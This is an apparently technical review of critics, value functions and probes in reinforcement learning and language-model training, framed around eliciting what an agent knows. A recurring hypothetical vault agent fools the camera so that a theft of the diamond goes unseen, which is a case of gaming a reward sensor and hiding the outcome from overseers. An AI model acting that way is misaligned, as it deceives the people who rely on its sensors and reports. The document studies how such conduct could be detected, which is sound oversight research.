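Pinto, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Asymmetric Actor Critic for Image-Based Robot Learning*, trained robots in simulation by giving the policy camera images and the critic the simulator's full state. The critic therefore had an object's exact position without learning to recognise the object in an image. Baisero and Amato (2021), in *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, pointed out that this was mainly a convenience in these tasks. The images showed almost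 the whole workspace without obstruction, so the policy's input contained nearly the same facts in a less usable form.

When the policy really cannot see everything, a critic that receives only the world state has a different problem, because it has no information about what the policy has learned. Baisero and Amato show this with a task called Heaven-Hell. The agent reaches a fork with heaven on one side and hell on the other, and it can find out which is which by first visiting a priest. An agent that has visited the priest has better prospects than one that has not, but the world state is the same in both cases, so the critic has to give them the same value.

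One experiment compared the outputs of three kinds of critic for an agent at the fork, varying heaven's position and whether the agent had visited the priest. The critic that received only the world state gave the same output before and after the visit. The critic that received only the agent's history gave the same output for both positions of heaven when the agent had not yet visited the priest. The critic that received both gave a different output in each of the four cases, with higher values after the visit. In two versions of the task, only agents trained with this combined critic learned to solve it.

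The combined critic's values average out to those of a critic that knows only the history:

V(h) = E[V(h, s)]

The average is over the world states s that are possible given the history h. In the worn lock example, if the critic can see the lock but the policy cannot, the critic outputs 10 when the lock is sound and 0 when it is not. The lock has a nine-in-ten chance of being sound, so the average is 9, which is the value for an agent that cannot see it. Baisero and Amato conclude from this relation that the world state helps the critic learn faster but gives the policy no better target on average. Being trained by this critic does not by itself give the policy the critic's knowledge of the lock.

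A critic can even need privileged information to use facts that the agent can see. *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Lambrechts, Ernst and Mahajan, 2025) gives an example with two labelled doors, one to a room with a treasure and one to a room with a tiger. Both rooms are completely dark, and the agent remembers only its latest observation. Once inside a room, it stays there forever and receives 1 per step in the treasure room or 0 per step in the tiger room.

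Under a policy that always enters, with γ = 0.9, the true values are 9 at the treasure door and 0 at the tiger door. A critic that receives only the latest observation gives "dark" a value of 5, the average of 10 and 0. Since both doors lead to "dark", temporal-difference learning gives each door a value of 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. The critic's input includes the label, which is all the best policy needs, but the critic's values do not depend on it. A critic that also receives the true state gives the two rooms values of 10 and 0, so its values for the doors are correct.

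Lambrechts and colleagues attribute this to aliasing, which occurs when different situations produce the same state in the agent. Their upper limit on the ordinary critic's average error includes a term for aliasing that is absent from the limit for the privileged critic. The result applies to critics that are weighted sums of fixed features. They also warn that the privileged critic's advantage values can be harder for the policy's update to fit.

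The critic's extra information can be less than the whole world state. *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic* (Ebi, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) proves that the critic can use any signal determined by the state without biasing the policy's updates. In the paper's experiments, well-chosen signals matched or outperformed the full state. A designer could thus give the vault's critic a pressure reading from the diamond's pedestal as its only extra information.

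Designers can only give a critic privileged information that they already have, which limits how much this helps with eliciting latent knowledge. They usually have it only in a simulator, and a critic that depends on it cannot run in a real building where nobody has the same reading. A critic also may not use the information it receives. In the small vault, the diamond's true location does not affect the reward under Screen, so training does not push a critic to carry that location beyond its input layer.

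### Where to look in each case

When the critic encodes information that the policy lacks, as with the worn lock or the identity of a Procgen level, its activations are worth examining as well as the policy's. This extra information is most likely to concern facts that change the return without changing the best action. These include dangers that the agent can do nothing about, which people may want to know about because they could intervene.

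When the policy represents facts that the critic doesn't, those facts tend to concern how the agent gets its results. In the vault, the critic can assign 10 to Screen without representing how the agent carries it out. A policy that hangs the picture successfully has to distinguish which places block the camera's view. A probe of the policy is therefore more likely than a probe of the critic to reveal that the agent is doing something to the camera. It may still reveal nothing about the diamond, which neither network needs to track.

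When the critic and the policy encode the same information in different forms, one network can help people interpret the other. Dumas and colleagues, for example, used the critic's outputs as labels for probes of the policy. But such a probe learns to reproduce the critic's estimate, including its mistakes. If the critic overvalues a position that the policy treats as dangerous, a probe that fits its labels perfectly will output the critic's overestimate.

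To tell these cases apart, researchers would need to probe both networks for the same fact, compare the results with probes on the raw observations, and then intervene to see whether each network uses what the probes found. Garcin and colleagues compared actor and critic but did not intervene on the information they measured, while Bush and colleagues intervened only to change what the agent did. Applying Bush and colleagues' method to the critic would show whether altering a planned route also changes the value the critic assigns to it.

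## Critics in the training of language models

Today's most capable agents run on language models. Such an agent has a critic only if its developer used a training method that produces one and kept the critic after training.

### A value at every token

In reinforcement learning for language models, the model is the policy. The state is the prompt plus all the text so far, including the output of any tools. Each action adds one token, which is a word or part of a word. The reward is usually zero until the text ends. The whole text is then scored by a reward model or an automatic check, such as a comparison with the known answer to a mathematics problem. Developers usually set γ to 1, so the return from any point in the text is the final score.

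PPO needs a critic, which for language models is typically a second language model. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual construction, in which developers copy either the reward model or the model as it was before reinforcement learning, and replace the part that chooses the next token with a value head, which outputs a single number. Training moves that number, at every token, toward the score that the finished text received. The critic starts with what the copied model had learned, but then trains separately from the policy.

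A critic and a reward model can start from the same weights, but *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) explains that the reward model stays fixed and scores finished text. The critic gives a value at every token and has to keep training, because the expected score changes as the policy changes.

When the final score is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, the value is again the probability of success. Suppose a language model runs the small vault by writing commands and gets 1 point if the camera shows the diamond at the end. The correct value is 0.9 once the model has committed to Guard and 1 once it has committed to Screen.

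Because intermediate steps receive no reward, the advantage of each one is the change in value across it. If a half-finished proof has a value of 0.5 and the next line raises it to 0.9, that line has an advantage of +0.4. If a mistake then lowers the value to 0.2, the mistake has an advantage of −0.7.

### Replacing the critic with an average

Kazemnejad and colleagues estimate that training a separate critic for a model with seven billion parameters takes 112 gigabytes of memory, about as much as the policy itself needs. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek used for its reasoning model R1, avoids this by replacing the critic with a group average. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and GRPO compares each answer's score with the average for the group.

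Suppose four answers score 1, 0, 0 and 1. Their average and standard deviation are both 0.5. GRPO subtracts the average from each score and divides the difference by the standard deviation.

| Answer | Score | Score minus average | Advantage given to every token |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | +0.5 | +1 |
| Second | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Third | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Fourth | 1 | +0.5 | +1 |

The first answer may contain a mistake that the model later corrected, but the mistaken tokens get +1 like all the others. If these were four attempts at the vault, and the model guarded the diamond in the first and hung up the picture in the fourth, training would reinforce both equally. If all four had scored the same, the model would learn nothing from the group.

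The average of 0.5 still estimates the value of the prompt before the model has written anything. But it comes from counting results, so no network has learned to compute it, and there is no such estimate for any later point in the answer. Researchers who want to examine the agent's forecast of its own success therefore have no component to look at that produces one.

### What the measurements show

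GRPO works well even though it ignores which steps mattered. One explanation is that the critics it replaced were poor at identifying those steps. Kazemnejad and colleagues tested this on mathematics problems. They had the model finish each partial solution 256 times and took the average score as its true value. They counted a critic's estimate as correct if it was within 0.05 of that value.

For DeepSeekMath 7B on competition problems, the critic's accuracy started low and rose to 65%. It sometimes rated hopeless partial solutions as promising, and promising ones as hopeless. It did even worse at comparing steps. For most of training, when given five possible next steps from the same point, it picked the best one about one time in five, the rate expected by chance.

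A routine check would not have revealed this. Developers often monitor explained variance, the share of the variation in returns that the critic's estimates account for:

EV = 1 − Var(G − V) / Var(G)

Explained variance was between 0.7 and 0.9 in these experiments, which normally indicates a well-trained critic. The wildfire simulator showed a similar pattern, with critics that predicted the team's return well but misjudged single actions. A critic can probably get a high explained variance by telling easy problems from hard ones. Most single steps barely change the chance of success, so missing their effects lowers explained variance only slightly.

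VinePPO, proposed by Kazemnejad and colleagues, keeps PPO but replaces the critic with sampling. At each step of a solution, the model writes nine continuations, and their average score serves as the value. This is easy with text because any partial solution can be fed back into the model. Between 70% and 90% of these estimates were correct by the same standard, and models trained with VinePPO solved more problems than those trained with PPO or GRPO. Each round of training took up to five times as long, but VinePPO still matched PPO's best accuracy in less total time. For eliciting latent knowledge, however, these estimates are less useful than a critic's output, because they require letting the agent act and observing the result, which doesn't help people who want to judge an action before it is taken.

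Some critic failures have causes that developers can fix. Yuan, Yue and colleagues (*What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, 2025) studied models that write long chains of thought, the working that comes before an answer. Under ordinary PPO, the models' answers became much shorter and their scores fell, which the researchers traced to two faults in the critic.

The first problem came from starting the critic as a copy of the reward model. A reward model learns to score finished answers and tends to give unfinished text a low score. Used as a critic, it outputs values that rise as the text gets longer, regardless of content. Every token then appears to improve the answer, and the earliest tokens appear to improve it most, because their advantages include all the later rises. This biased training toward short answers.

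The second fault concerns how news of the final score reaches earlier tokens. PPO usually computes an advantage from the temporal-difference errors of all later steps, giving less weight to distant ones:

Âₜ = δₜ + λδₜ₊₁ + λ²δₜ₊₂ + …

When λ is 0.95, a common setting, an error 100 tokens ahead has a weight of 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.006. The critic's training targets use the same weights, so in an answer thousands of tokens long, the critic's early estimates are trained almost entirely on its own later estimates.

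Yuan and colleagues therefore trained the critic in advance on answers from a fixed policy, and set λ to 1 for the critic but below 1 for the policy. They tested a 32-billion-parameter model on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition.

| Training method | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 5.6% |
| PPO with the critic trained in advance | 29.4% |
| GRPO | 35.8% |
| PPO with both changes | 41.9% |

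With longer answers allowed, the corrected PPO reached 48.8% and GRPO 38.9%. *VAPO* (2025), also from ByteDance, builds on these changes and reports 60.4% on AIME 2024, over 10 points more than the best earlier method without a critic. VAPO also adds training on correct answers and other changes unrelated to the critic, so we can't attribute the whole gap to the critic.

### Critics for long agent tasks

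In 2026 several groups brought critics back for agents doing tasks with many steps, such as fixing a fault in a large program. One reason is that GRPO has to wait for the slowest attempt in each group, and some settings allow only one attempt. In *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Hou, Li and colleagues (2026) train on each attempt as soon as it ends, using a critic that updates twice for every policy update. Replacing the critic with a running average of recent scores on the same prompt lowered accuracy on AIME 2025 from 97.3% to 79.8%, which is good evidence that the critic's estimates helped training.

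Another reason is that a single score for a long task gives little guidance about the steps within it. *From Outcomes to Steps* (Liu, Kai and colleagues, 2026) tested ordinary PPO critics on simulated household tasks and online shopping. Far from the end of a task, the critics ranked alternative actions barely better than chance. The proposed remedy, SCALE, gives the critic a second head that predicts the probability of completing the task, and rewards actions that raise that probability.

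SCALE also reduces the influence of this second forecast when it is unreliable. If half of all attempts succeed, always predicting 0.5 gives an average squared error of 0.25. A head with an error of 0.15 improves on this by 40%, so it gets a factor of 0.4, which SCALE multiplies by the head's explained variance. A head that does no better than the constant guess gets no influence. Without the second head, the score on a test of tool use fell from 51.75 to 43.25. An attempt still counts as a success if it passes the test's own check, so if that check used the vault's camera, the second head would also favor Screen.

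A critic can also help to decide where sampling is worth the cost. Jiang, Jurayj and colleagues (2026), in *FOCUS*, have the agent continue from the intermediate points where more attempts should reduce the critic's error the most. They then blend the critic's estimate V with the average result Ḡ of n continuations:

Ṽ = (κV + nḠ) / (κ + n)

In the experiments, κ is 1, so the critic's estimate has the same weight as one continuation. If the critic outputs 0.8 and three continuations average 0.4, the blended value is 0.5.

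The table compares the three methods with GRPO, each on the same underlying model. The scores are percentages.

| Method | Test | Score with the critic | Score with GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues' method | Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 97.3 | 93.5 |
| Hou and colleagues' method | Repairing software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 29.8 | 27.0 |
| SCALE | Operating apps (AppWorld) | 49.1 | 31.7 |
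| FOCUS | Searching documents (BrowseComp-Plus) | 55.4 | 48.2 |

These gains come from repaired critics. On AppWorld, ordinary PPO scored 26.7, below GRPO, and a newer method without a critic scored 50.4, slightly above SCALE. In *Agentic ESOpt* (2026), PPO beat GRPO on 5-step tasks (90.6% to 85.4%) but lost on 10-step tasks (56.3% to 67.7%). On 15-step tasks, PPO was ineffective, while GRPO reached 40.6%. *ProAct* (2026) replaces learned critics with sampled returns for long tasks because the critics' estimates vary too much.

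Changes made to stabilize training can alter what a critic predicts. Developers often discard answers that hit the length limit, because their scores are unreliable. Zhou, Mang and colleagues (2026) point out in *EasyPPO* that a critic trained only on the remaining answers predicts the average score of answers that finish. Suppose the model finishes half its answers to a prompt, and the finished answers average 0.8 while the rest score 0. The true value is 0.4, but this critic learns to output 0.8. When Zhou and colleagues filtered the data for both the policy and the critic in a coding experiment, the scores of finished answers rose, but nearly all answers came to exceed the limit. They now filter only the policy's data.

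The output of the critic for KAT-Coder-V2.5, a coding model, is even further from a forecast. According to the *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), the critic could receive the software test results, the agent's later steps and even the final pass or fail. A critic that receives the final result can copy it. Its output may help train the policy, but it does not show what anyone could have predicted at the time. Ebi and colleagues' proof that extra information leaves the policy's updates unbiased doesn't cover this design either, because the current state does not determine the final result.

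### What remains after training

A language model needs only its policy to write text, so developers usually drop the critic after training. The KAT-Coder report states that only the actor is deployed. The deployed agent then has no output that predicts how well it will do, even if the critic produced such a prediction at every token during training.

A developer could keep the critic after training and run it alongside the agent. Its values would apply to the policy as it was at the end of training, on tasks like those used in training, and any later change to the model would make them less reliable. If a model was trained without a critic, a developer could fit one afterwards using Yuan and colleagues' advance training, which holds the policy fixed and trains a critic on the results of its answers. But this critic would be a new network with its own training, so it could predict the agent's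 failures even if the agent did not foresee them.

Some developers have published which method they used. GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters, was trained partly with Hou and colleagues' method, which uses a critic. Yuan and colleagues report using their own method on an internal ByteDance model. DeepSeek has disclosed that it used GRPO for R1. According to a summary on daily.dev, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman has discussed in an interview why value functions are currently unpopular. None of these sources shows whether OpenAI, Anthropic or Google used a critic in training their current flagship models.

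### Forecasts of success inside the model

A model without a critic may still carry information about how likely it is to succeed. Researchers look for this information by training probes on the model's activations to predict whether the model later succeeds. Such a probe, if linear, is much like a value head trained with the model's other weights frozen.

The usual measure of these probes is AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), a probe on the activations at the last token of the prompt scored 0.881 at predicting whether the model's code would pass its tests. Prompt length alone scored 0.657. So the activations contained a good deal of information about the outcome before the model had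 written any code.

Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, asked what kind of difficulty such probes detect. They used competition problems with known difficulty for students and known success rates for the model. Probes on the model's activations predicted difficulty for students much better (rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.87) than the model's own success rate (0.40 to 0.64). This matters for eliciting latent knowledge because a probe trained on problems that students and the model find equally hard may learn to predict difficulty for students, and so mislead people about problems where the two differ.

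The signal also weakened as the model reasoned for longer. For the open model GPT-OSS-20B, accuracy on mathematics rose from 86.6% to 92.0% between its lowest and highest reasoning settings, while the linear probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A small neural network probe still reached 0.76 at the highest setting, which suggests that much of the information was still present but harder for a linear probe to extract. However, the neural network did worse than the linear probe at predicting the success rate rather than a single pass or fail. Longer reasoning may also make the outcome depend more on what happens after the prompt, which no probe on the prompt can detect.

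One can also probe the model after it has started reasoning. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) did this for a model that passes its activations through the same layers repeatedly. After 48 tokens, in cases where the model had not yet stated an answer, a probe predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for surface features of the text. However, a separate language model trained to judge the visible text predicted correctness better than the surface features did, and the probe did not outperform it across different questions. The activations therefore contained information that the surface features did not capture, but a capable reader might be able to infer the same information from the text.

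These results show that the model contains information about success, but not that it uses this information as a forecast when generating text. The probes' labels come from tests and answer keys, so the probes predict the recorded result, as a critic does.

The other option is to ask the model how confident it is. Lugoloobi and colleagues cite a 2022 finding by Kadavath and colleagues that language models could predict whether their own answers were correct when prompted for a probability. Stated confidence has an advantage over a critic, because one can ask about anything, including whether the diamond is still in the vault. But the policy produces the reply, so training on human approval can shape it like any other text. Good calibration on questions with known answers does not show whether the model would report a theft that the camera doesn't show or give the probability that a person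 watching the camera would accept.

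## General value functions and the Horde architecture

A general value function (GVF) makes the same kind of forecast as a critic, but it can forecast any number that the agent's software records at each step, not just reward. Examples include a temperature, a light reading or a count of elapsed steps. If the vault's owner cares about the diamond rather than the camera picture, a GVF can forecast a signal that depends more directly on the diamond than the reward does.

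Rafiee (2018), in *Predictive Knowledge in Robots*, gives everyday examples of knowledge as prediction. Knowing that a box is heavy means predicting that lifting it will take effort, and knowing that coffee is hot means predicting that touching it will burn. Rafiee adds that such predictions need not make sense to people. A robot could measure its distance from a wall by predicting how many times its wheels will turn before it gets there.

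### Four question functions

Sutton and colleagues define a GVF by four functions, which together fix the question that the forecast answers:

- the policy π, which is the way of behaving that the question is about
- the stopping rule γ(s), which is the probability that the sum continues after the agent arrives in state s
- the cumulant c(s), which is the amount added on arriving in state s
- the terminal value z(s), which is added once, in the state where the sum stops

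If T is the step at which the sum stops, the GVF is

q(s, a; π, γ, c, z) = E[c(Sₜ₊₁) + c(Sₜ₊₂) + … + c(S_T) + z(S_T) | Sₜ = s, Aₜ = a]

where the agent takes action a first and follows π afterwards. Only the sum stops at T, and the agent carries on as before. For example, a runner's spouse may want a forecast that stops when the runner comes home for dinner, long after the race is over.

An ordinary value function is a GVF whose cumulant is the reward, whose terminal value is 0 and whose γ is constant. If γ is 0.9, the sum has a 10% chance of stopping at each step, so a signal two steps ahead has a 90% chance of being included. The expected total is the same as with discounting by 0.9. Successor features are a list of GVFs that share a policy, each with one feature as its cumulant.

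A separate terminal value function z is convenient but unnecessary. In *GQ(λ) Quick Reference and Implementation Guide*, White and Sutton (2017) instead add (1 − γ(s))z(s) to the cumulant, which gives the same expected total with three question functions rather than four.

### Three questions in this form

The table shows three plain questions in this form. The first comes from a robot experiment. Modayil, White and colleagues ask the second in *Acquiring a Broad Range of Empirical Knowledge in Real Time*, where they also give the sum a small chance of stopping at every step, so it covers about two seconds.

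| Question | Policy | Cumulant | The sum stops when | Terminal value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How long until I reach an obstacle if I drive forward? | Always drive forward | 1 per step | The front proximity reading passes a threshold | 0 |
| How hot will this motor be when the light sensor reaches its maximum? | The robot's usual behaviour | 0 | The light sensor reaches its maximum | The motor's temperature |
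| If I follow this wall to its end, will I be near an obstacle? | Follow the wall | 0 | The side sensor no longer detects a wall | The output of a second GVF for "near an obstacle" |

Sutton and colleagues use the third question to show how forecasts can build on each other. They use one GVF to define "near an obstacle" as the probability of a high bump-sensor reading within a few seconds of random movement. Another GVF uses that probability as its terminal value, so it forecasts what the other GVF's forecast will be.

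The robot's software can compute every entry in the table from its own data. "Obstacle" in the first row means a high reading on an infrared sensor, so an object that reflects no infrared light would not count as one.

### Demons and off-policy learning

Horde learns many GVFs in parallel, each with its own small learner, which Sutton and colleagues call a demon. A prediction demon forecasts what would happen under a fixed policy. A control demon's policy always takes the action that the demon forecasts to be best, so the demon learns to make its cumulant large. If the cumulant is the front light reading, for example, it learns to drive towards the light. A prediction demon can also forecast what would happen under a control demon's policy, such as how much power the drive to the light would use.

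A robot's demons may learn about thousands of ways of behaving, but the robot can follow only one at a time. The demons therefore need off-policy learning, which is learning about one policy (the target policy) from data produced by another (the behaviour policy). Modayil and colleagues give the example of predicting how long a car would take to stop under braking. Drivers often touch the brakes without stopping completely, and off-policy learning can use the data from all of those moments.

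Ordinary temporal-difference learning can diverge in this setting, with estimates that grow without limit. *GQ(lambda)* (Maei and Sutton, 2010) introduced a prediction algorithm meant to avoid this, and Maei and colleagues (2010) extended the approach to control in *Toward Off-Policy Learning Control with Function Approximation*. They call the control case latent learning because the agent learns the best policy without displaying it. Watching such an agent would not be enough to find out what it had learned to do.

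### The GQ(λ) update

Besides the question functions, GQ(λ) needs three answer functions, which affect the quality of the forecast but not its meaning. These are the features φ(s, a), a list of numbers describing the situation and action; the behaviour policy b; and the trace rate λ, which controls how far back each error is used to correct earlier forecasts. White and Sutton add a fourth, an interest function, which marks the situations where accuracy matters most. The forecast is a weighted sum of the features, θᵀφ(s, a), and learning adjusts the weights θ.

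After each action, the algorithm first averages the features of the next state over the actions that the target policy might take there:

φ̄ = Σₐ π(Sₜ₊₁, a) φ(Sₜ₊₁, a)

The robot doesn't have to take any of those actions. The algorithm then computes the error:

δ = c(Sₜ₊₁) + (1 − γ(Sₜ₊₁)) z(Sₜ₊₁) + γ(Sₜ₊₁) θᵀφ̄ − θᵀφ(Sₜ, Aₜ)

Suppose a demon forecasts 12 steps to an obstacle, and after one step forward it forecasts 10. The error is 1 + 10 − 12 = −1, so the first forecast was too high by one step. If the robot has just reached the obstacle, γ is 0, which removes the next forecast from the formula.

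Next comes the trace e, a fading record of recently active features, which determines how much each weight changes in response to the error:

eₜ = φ(Sₜ, Aₜ) + γ(Sₜ) λ(Sₜ) [π(Sₜ, Aₜ) / b(Sₜ, Aₜ)] eₜ₋₁

The ratio in brackets corrects for the difference between the two policies. If the robot picks among five actions at random and the target policy always drives forward, the ratio is 5 when the robot drives forward and 0 otherwise. A ratio of 0 erases the record, because what happens after a turn doesn't show what would have happened if the robot had kept driving forward.

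Finally, the algorithm updates θ and a second set of weights, w:

θ ← θ + α[δe − γ(Sₜ₊₁)(1 − λ(Sₜ₊₁))(wᵀe)φ̄]

w ← w + β[δe − (wᵀφ(Sₜ, Aₜ))φ(Sₜ, Aₜ)]

Here α and β are step sizes. The first part of the θ update is ordinary temporal-difference learning. The second part accounts for how changing θ also changes the forecast for the next state, which θ is being trained to match. The algorithm estimates the size of this effect by training w to predict the error from the features. The computation per update grows only in proportion to the number of features, so a laptop can run thousands of demons at once.

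### Horde on a robot

Sutton and colleagues tested Horde on the Critterbot, a wheeled robot with sensors for light, heat, sound, magnetic fields and nearby objects. In the first experiment, the robot cycled between driving forward, reversing and resting, while one demon learned the first question in the table. Its forecasts came to match the number of steps the robot actually took in all three proximity-sensor ranges that the researchers plotted. Another demon forecast how long a spinning robot would take to stop. Its forecasts adjusted when the researchers moved the robot from carpet to a stand that held it in the air, and again when they later moved it to a wooden floor.

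The third experiment tested off-policy control. The robot turned left, turned right or stopped at random for 100,000 steps, or just under three hours. Meanwhile, eight control demons each learned to maximise a different sensor reading. The researchers sometimes paused learning and gave each demon control for 250 steps, and all eight eventually performed nearly as well as possible. A single demon that controlled the robot while it learned needed about 25,000 steps, so learning the eight policies one after another would have taken about twice as long.

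In the last experiment, the robot drove at random for 8.5 hours in a pen with a bright light on one side. When a demon trained on that data took control with the robot facing away from the light, the robot typically turned at once and drove to it. These experiments are small demonstrations on one robot, and each needed its own features and settings.

### Thousands of forecasts at once

*Multi-timescale Nexting in a Reinforcement Learning Robot* (Modayil, White and Sutton, 2011) tested whether one set of features and settings would work for many forecasts. "Nexting" is a psychologist's term for the constant small predictions people make about what they will sense next. The robot followed the walls of a two-metre pen for 3 hours and 20 minutes while it learned 2,160 forecasts. The cumulants were the robot's 53 sensor readings and 487 of its features, each predicted at four time scales from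 0.1 to 8 seconds. The longest time scale had a γ of 0.9875, which gives an average of 80 steps of 0.1 seconds.

A laptop updated all the forecasts in 55 milliseconds, within the 100 available per step. Most of the improvement came in the first 30 minutes. The robot passed a lamp on each lap, and its 8-second forecast for one light sensor rose and fell before the reading did. By the end, this forecast's error was almost as low as the error from the best possible weights for the same features, which the researchers calculated afterwards from the full record. Modayil and colleagues report in their later paper that every forecast did better than the best constant guess.

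All of those forecasts were about the one policy the robot was following. *Scaling Life-long Off-policy Learning* (White, Modayil and Sutton, 2012) added forecasts about other policies. The robot moved at random while it learned 795 forecasts, one for each combination of 53 sensors, three time scales and five policies, such as always reversing. To check the forecasts, the robot interrupted its random movement about every five seconds, followed one of the five policies for five seconds, and compared the result with its forecasts. The forecasts explained a substantial part of the variation in these results, and none diverged, although some had diverged in earlier runs with larger step sizes.

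The checks took half of the 7.3 hours, so they would be impractical for many more policies. White and colleagues therefore estimated the part of the Bellman error (the disagreement between each forecast and the one that follows it) that the features could correct. On 265 of the forecasts, this estimate rose and fell much as the tested error did. The robot then learned 1,000 forecasts about 1,000 randomly generated policies, and the estimated error fell over seven hours.

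Nobody tested those 1,000 forecasts by following the policies, and the Bellman error is a weak substitute for that test. A learner whose only feature is a constant can reduce this error to zero by giving the same average forecast in every situation.

### Remaining life and type of failure

*General Value Functions for Remaining Useful Life and Failure-Mode Prediction* (Yan, Sarabi and colleagues, 2026) uses GVFs to predict when a machine will fail and how. The forecast of remaining life has a cumulant of 1 for each operating cycle and stops at failure. Each type of failure has its own forecast, with a cumulant of 1 only on the step when that failure happens. If γ is 1 until the machine fails, the value of this forecast is the probability of that type of failure. The machine simply runs, so there is no policy to choose, and one network computes all the forecasts.

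Temporal-difference learning can use fragments of a machine's history, but the ordinary method, training a network directly on remaining life, requires records that run to failure. Yan and colleagues compared the two methods on NASA's simulated jet engines, using the same kind of network for both. The table gives the average error in remaining life as a percentage of the engine's lifetime. In the last two columns, training used short anonymous fragments drawn from a tenth of the available pool.

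| Engines | GVF, full records | Direct, full records | GVF, fragments | Direct, fragments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One operating condition, one fault | 22.4 | 28.3 | 22.8 | 41.0 |
| Six conditions, one fault | 21.8 | 22.3 | 25.7 | 63.3 |
| One condition, two faults | 21.2 | 28.7 | 24.8 | 65.3 |
| Six conditions, two faults | 20.1 | 21.8 | 24.4 | 61.8 |

Yan and colleagues chose settings based on their error on the test engines, so all of these figures may be optimistic. With full records, the two methods identified the type of failure about equally well.

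The engine experiments also show how the stopping rule changes what a forecast means. The forecasts of failure type used a γ of 0.995, which weights earlier failures more heavily. Suppose two types of failure are equally likely, one after 20 cycles and the other after 200. Their forecasts are 0.5 × 0.995¹⁹ = 0.45 and 0.5 × 0.995¹⁹⁹ = 0.18. Someone who rescaled these to add up to 1 and read them as probabilities would give the earlier failure a 71% chance.

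### The weight on the pedestal

Suppose the pedestal in the small vault contains a scale. We can add a GVF whose cumulant is 1 on each step when the scale registers the diamond's weight, with γ at 0.9 as before. Guard keeps the diamond nine times in ten, so the forecast under Guard is 0.9 × 10 = 9. Under Screen the thief takes the diamond, so the forecast is 0.

| Forecast | Guard | Screen |
|---|---|---|
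| Reward, from the camera | 9 | 10 |
| Weight on the pedestal | 9 | 0 |

The agent would still choose Screen, because only the first row affects its reward. But a person who read both rows beforehand would have a reason to stop it. The training data for the second row come from the scale, so nobody has to judge whether the diamond looks safe.

The forecast would be easier to read if the sum stopped when the owner next opened the vault. The cumulant would be 0, and the terminal value would be 1 if the scale registers the diamond and 0 otherwise. The forecasts would then be probabilities, 0.9 for Guard and 0 for Screen, and a brief fault in the scale before the owner arrives would not affect them.

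As with the critic, if the agent has only experienced Guard, its data don't determine the forecast for Screen. To learn that forecast, the agent would have to try Screen in a simulator, or try it for real and lose some diamonds, unless the network generalised correctly from other thefts. The scale is also another sensor, and a thief could keep its reading unchanged by leaving an equal weight behind.

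### When a low error is misleading

A GVF can have a low average error and still be useless as a warning. Suppose the scale registers the diamond for 1,000 steps before a thief, whose approach was visible, takes it. One forecast is 10 whenever the scale registers the diamond, so it only restates the current reading. Its average squared error over the 1,000 steps is about 0.5, because it is badly wrong only in the last 20 or so. A second forecast falls as the thief approaches but is off by 1 at every step, so its average squared error is 1. Selecting the forecast with the lower average error would mean choosing the first, even though it gives no warning of the theft.

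Kearney, Koop and Pilarski (2020), in *What's a good prediction?*, found this problem in an experiment in the video game Minecraft. Their agent moved around a walled pen and learned to forecast whether it would touch something if it reached out. One forecast used features from the image, and the other used a single constant feature. The second forecast could change only when the agent touched a wall, so it followed the touch signal without anticipating it. Yet it had the lower error on a standard measure, which also estimates the Bellman error.

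The difference became clear when Kearney and colleagues used each touch forecast as the cumulant for two more, which predicted whether the agent would touch something after turning left or right. Those built on the constant-feature forecast were badly wrong. For instance, they indicated a wall on the agent's left even as it turned away from the wall. The standard error measure barely reflected these mistakes, and the researchers could see them only because the pen was simple enough for them to know the right answers.

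*When is a Prediction Knowledge?* (Kearney and Pilarski, 2019) reports the same pattern in data from a robotic arm, where a forecast that trailed the elbow's angle had a lower error than one that anticipated it. The paper concludes that accuracy alone does not make a prediction knowledge, because a system can respond reliably to a signal without understanding what produces it.

The problem does not arise everywhere. When Modayil and colleagues compared methods on the 8-second light forecast in the Critterbot's pen, a learner with only a constant feature had the highest error. Testing forecasts just before a change would also expose any that only follow their signal, and White and Sutton's interest function can direct learning towards those moments. But someone has to know which moments matter and have records of them, which is difficult for a kind of theft that has never happened.

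Kearney and colleagues propose examining the learner's internals as well. Their method gives each feature its own step size, which shrinks as that feature's weight settles. A useful forecast should rely on features with large weights and small step sizes, and the ratio of the two separated the good touch forecast from the bad one. This indicates whether the features suit the question, but not whether the question was a good one to ask.

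Some evidence also suggests that GVFs can be useful in practice. Modayil and colleagues describe a robotic arm for training amputees, who often have to cycle through the joints to reach the one they want to move. Within 15 minutes, the system learned to anticipate which joint the user would move next, using four forecasts. Offering the most likely joint first would have saved an estimated 1.5 minutes compared with the best fixed order, in a session where the user spent 10.4 minutes switching. The researchers calculated this from a recording, and no user tried the new order.

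### Who chooses the questions

In the robot experiments, the designers chose what to predict. Kearney and Pilarski point out that engineers also chose the predictions by hand in applications such as bionic limbs and laser welding. Modayil and colleagues mention a proposal that a large and varied enough set of predictions could represent all knowledge of the world, but someone or something would still have to select the set.

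Some agents choose their own prediction questions. In *Discovery of Useful Questions as Auxiliary Tasks*, Veeriah, Hessel and colleagues (2019) use meta-gradients to adjust the questions according to how learning the answers affects the agent's main task. *Discovering Object-Centric Generalized Value Functions From Pixels* (2023) applies the idea to images. One network separates the scene into objects and produces a cumulant for each, and the agent uses the resulting predictions as part of its input.

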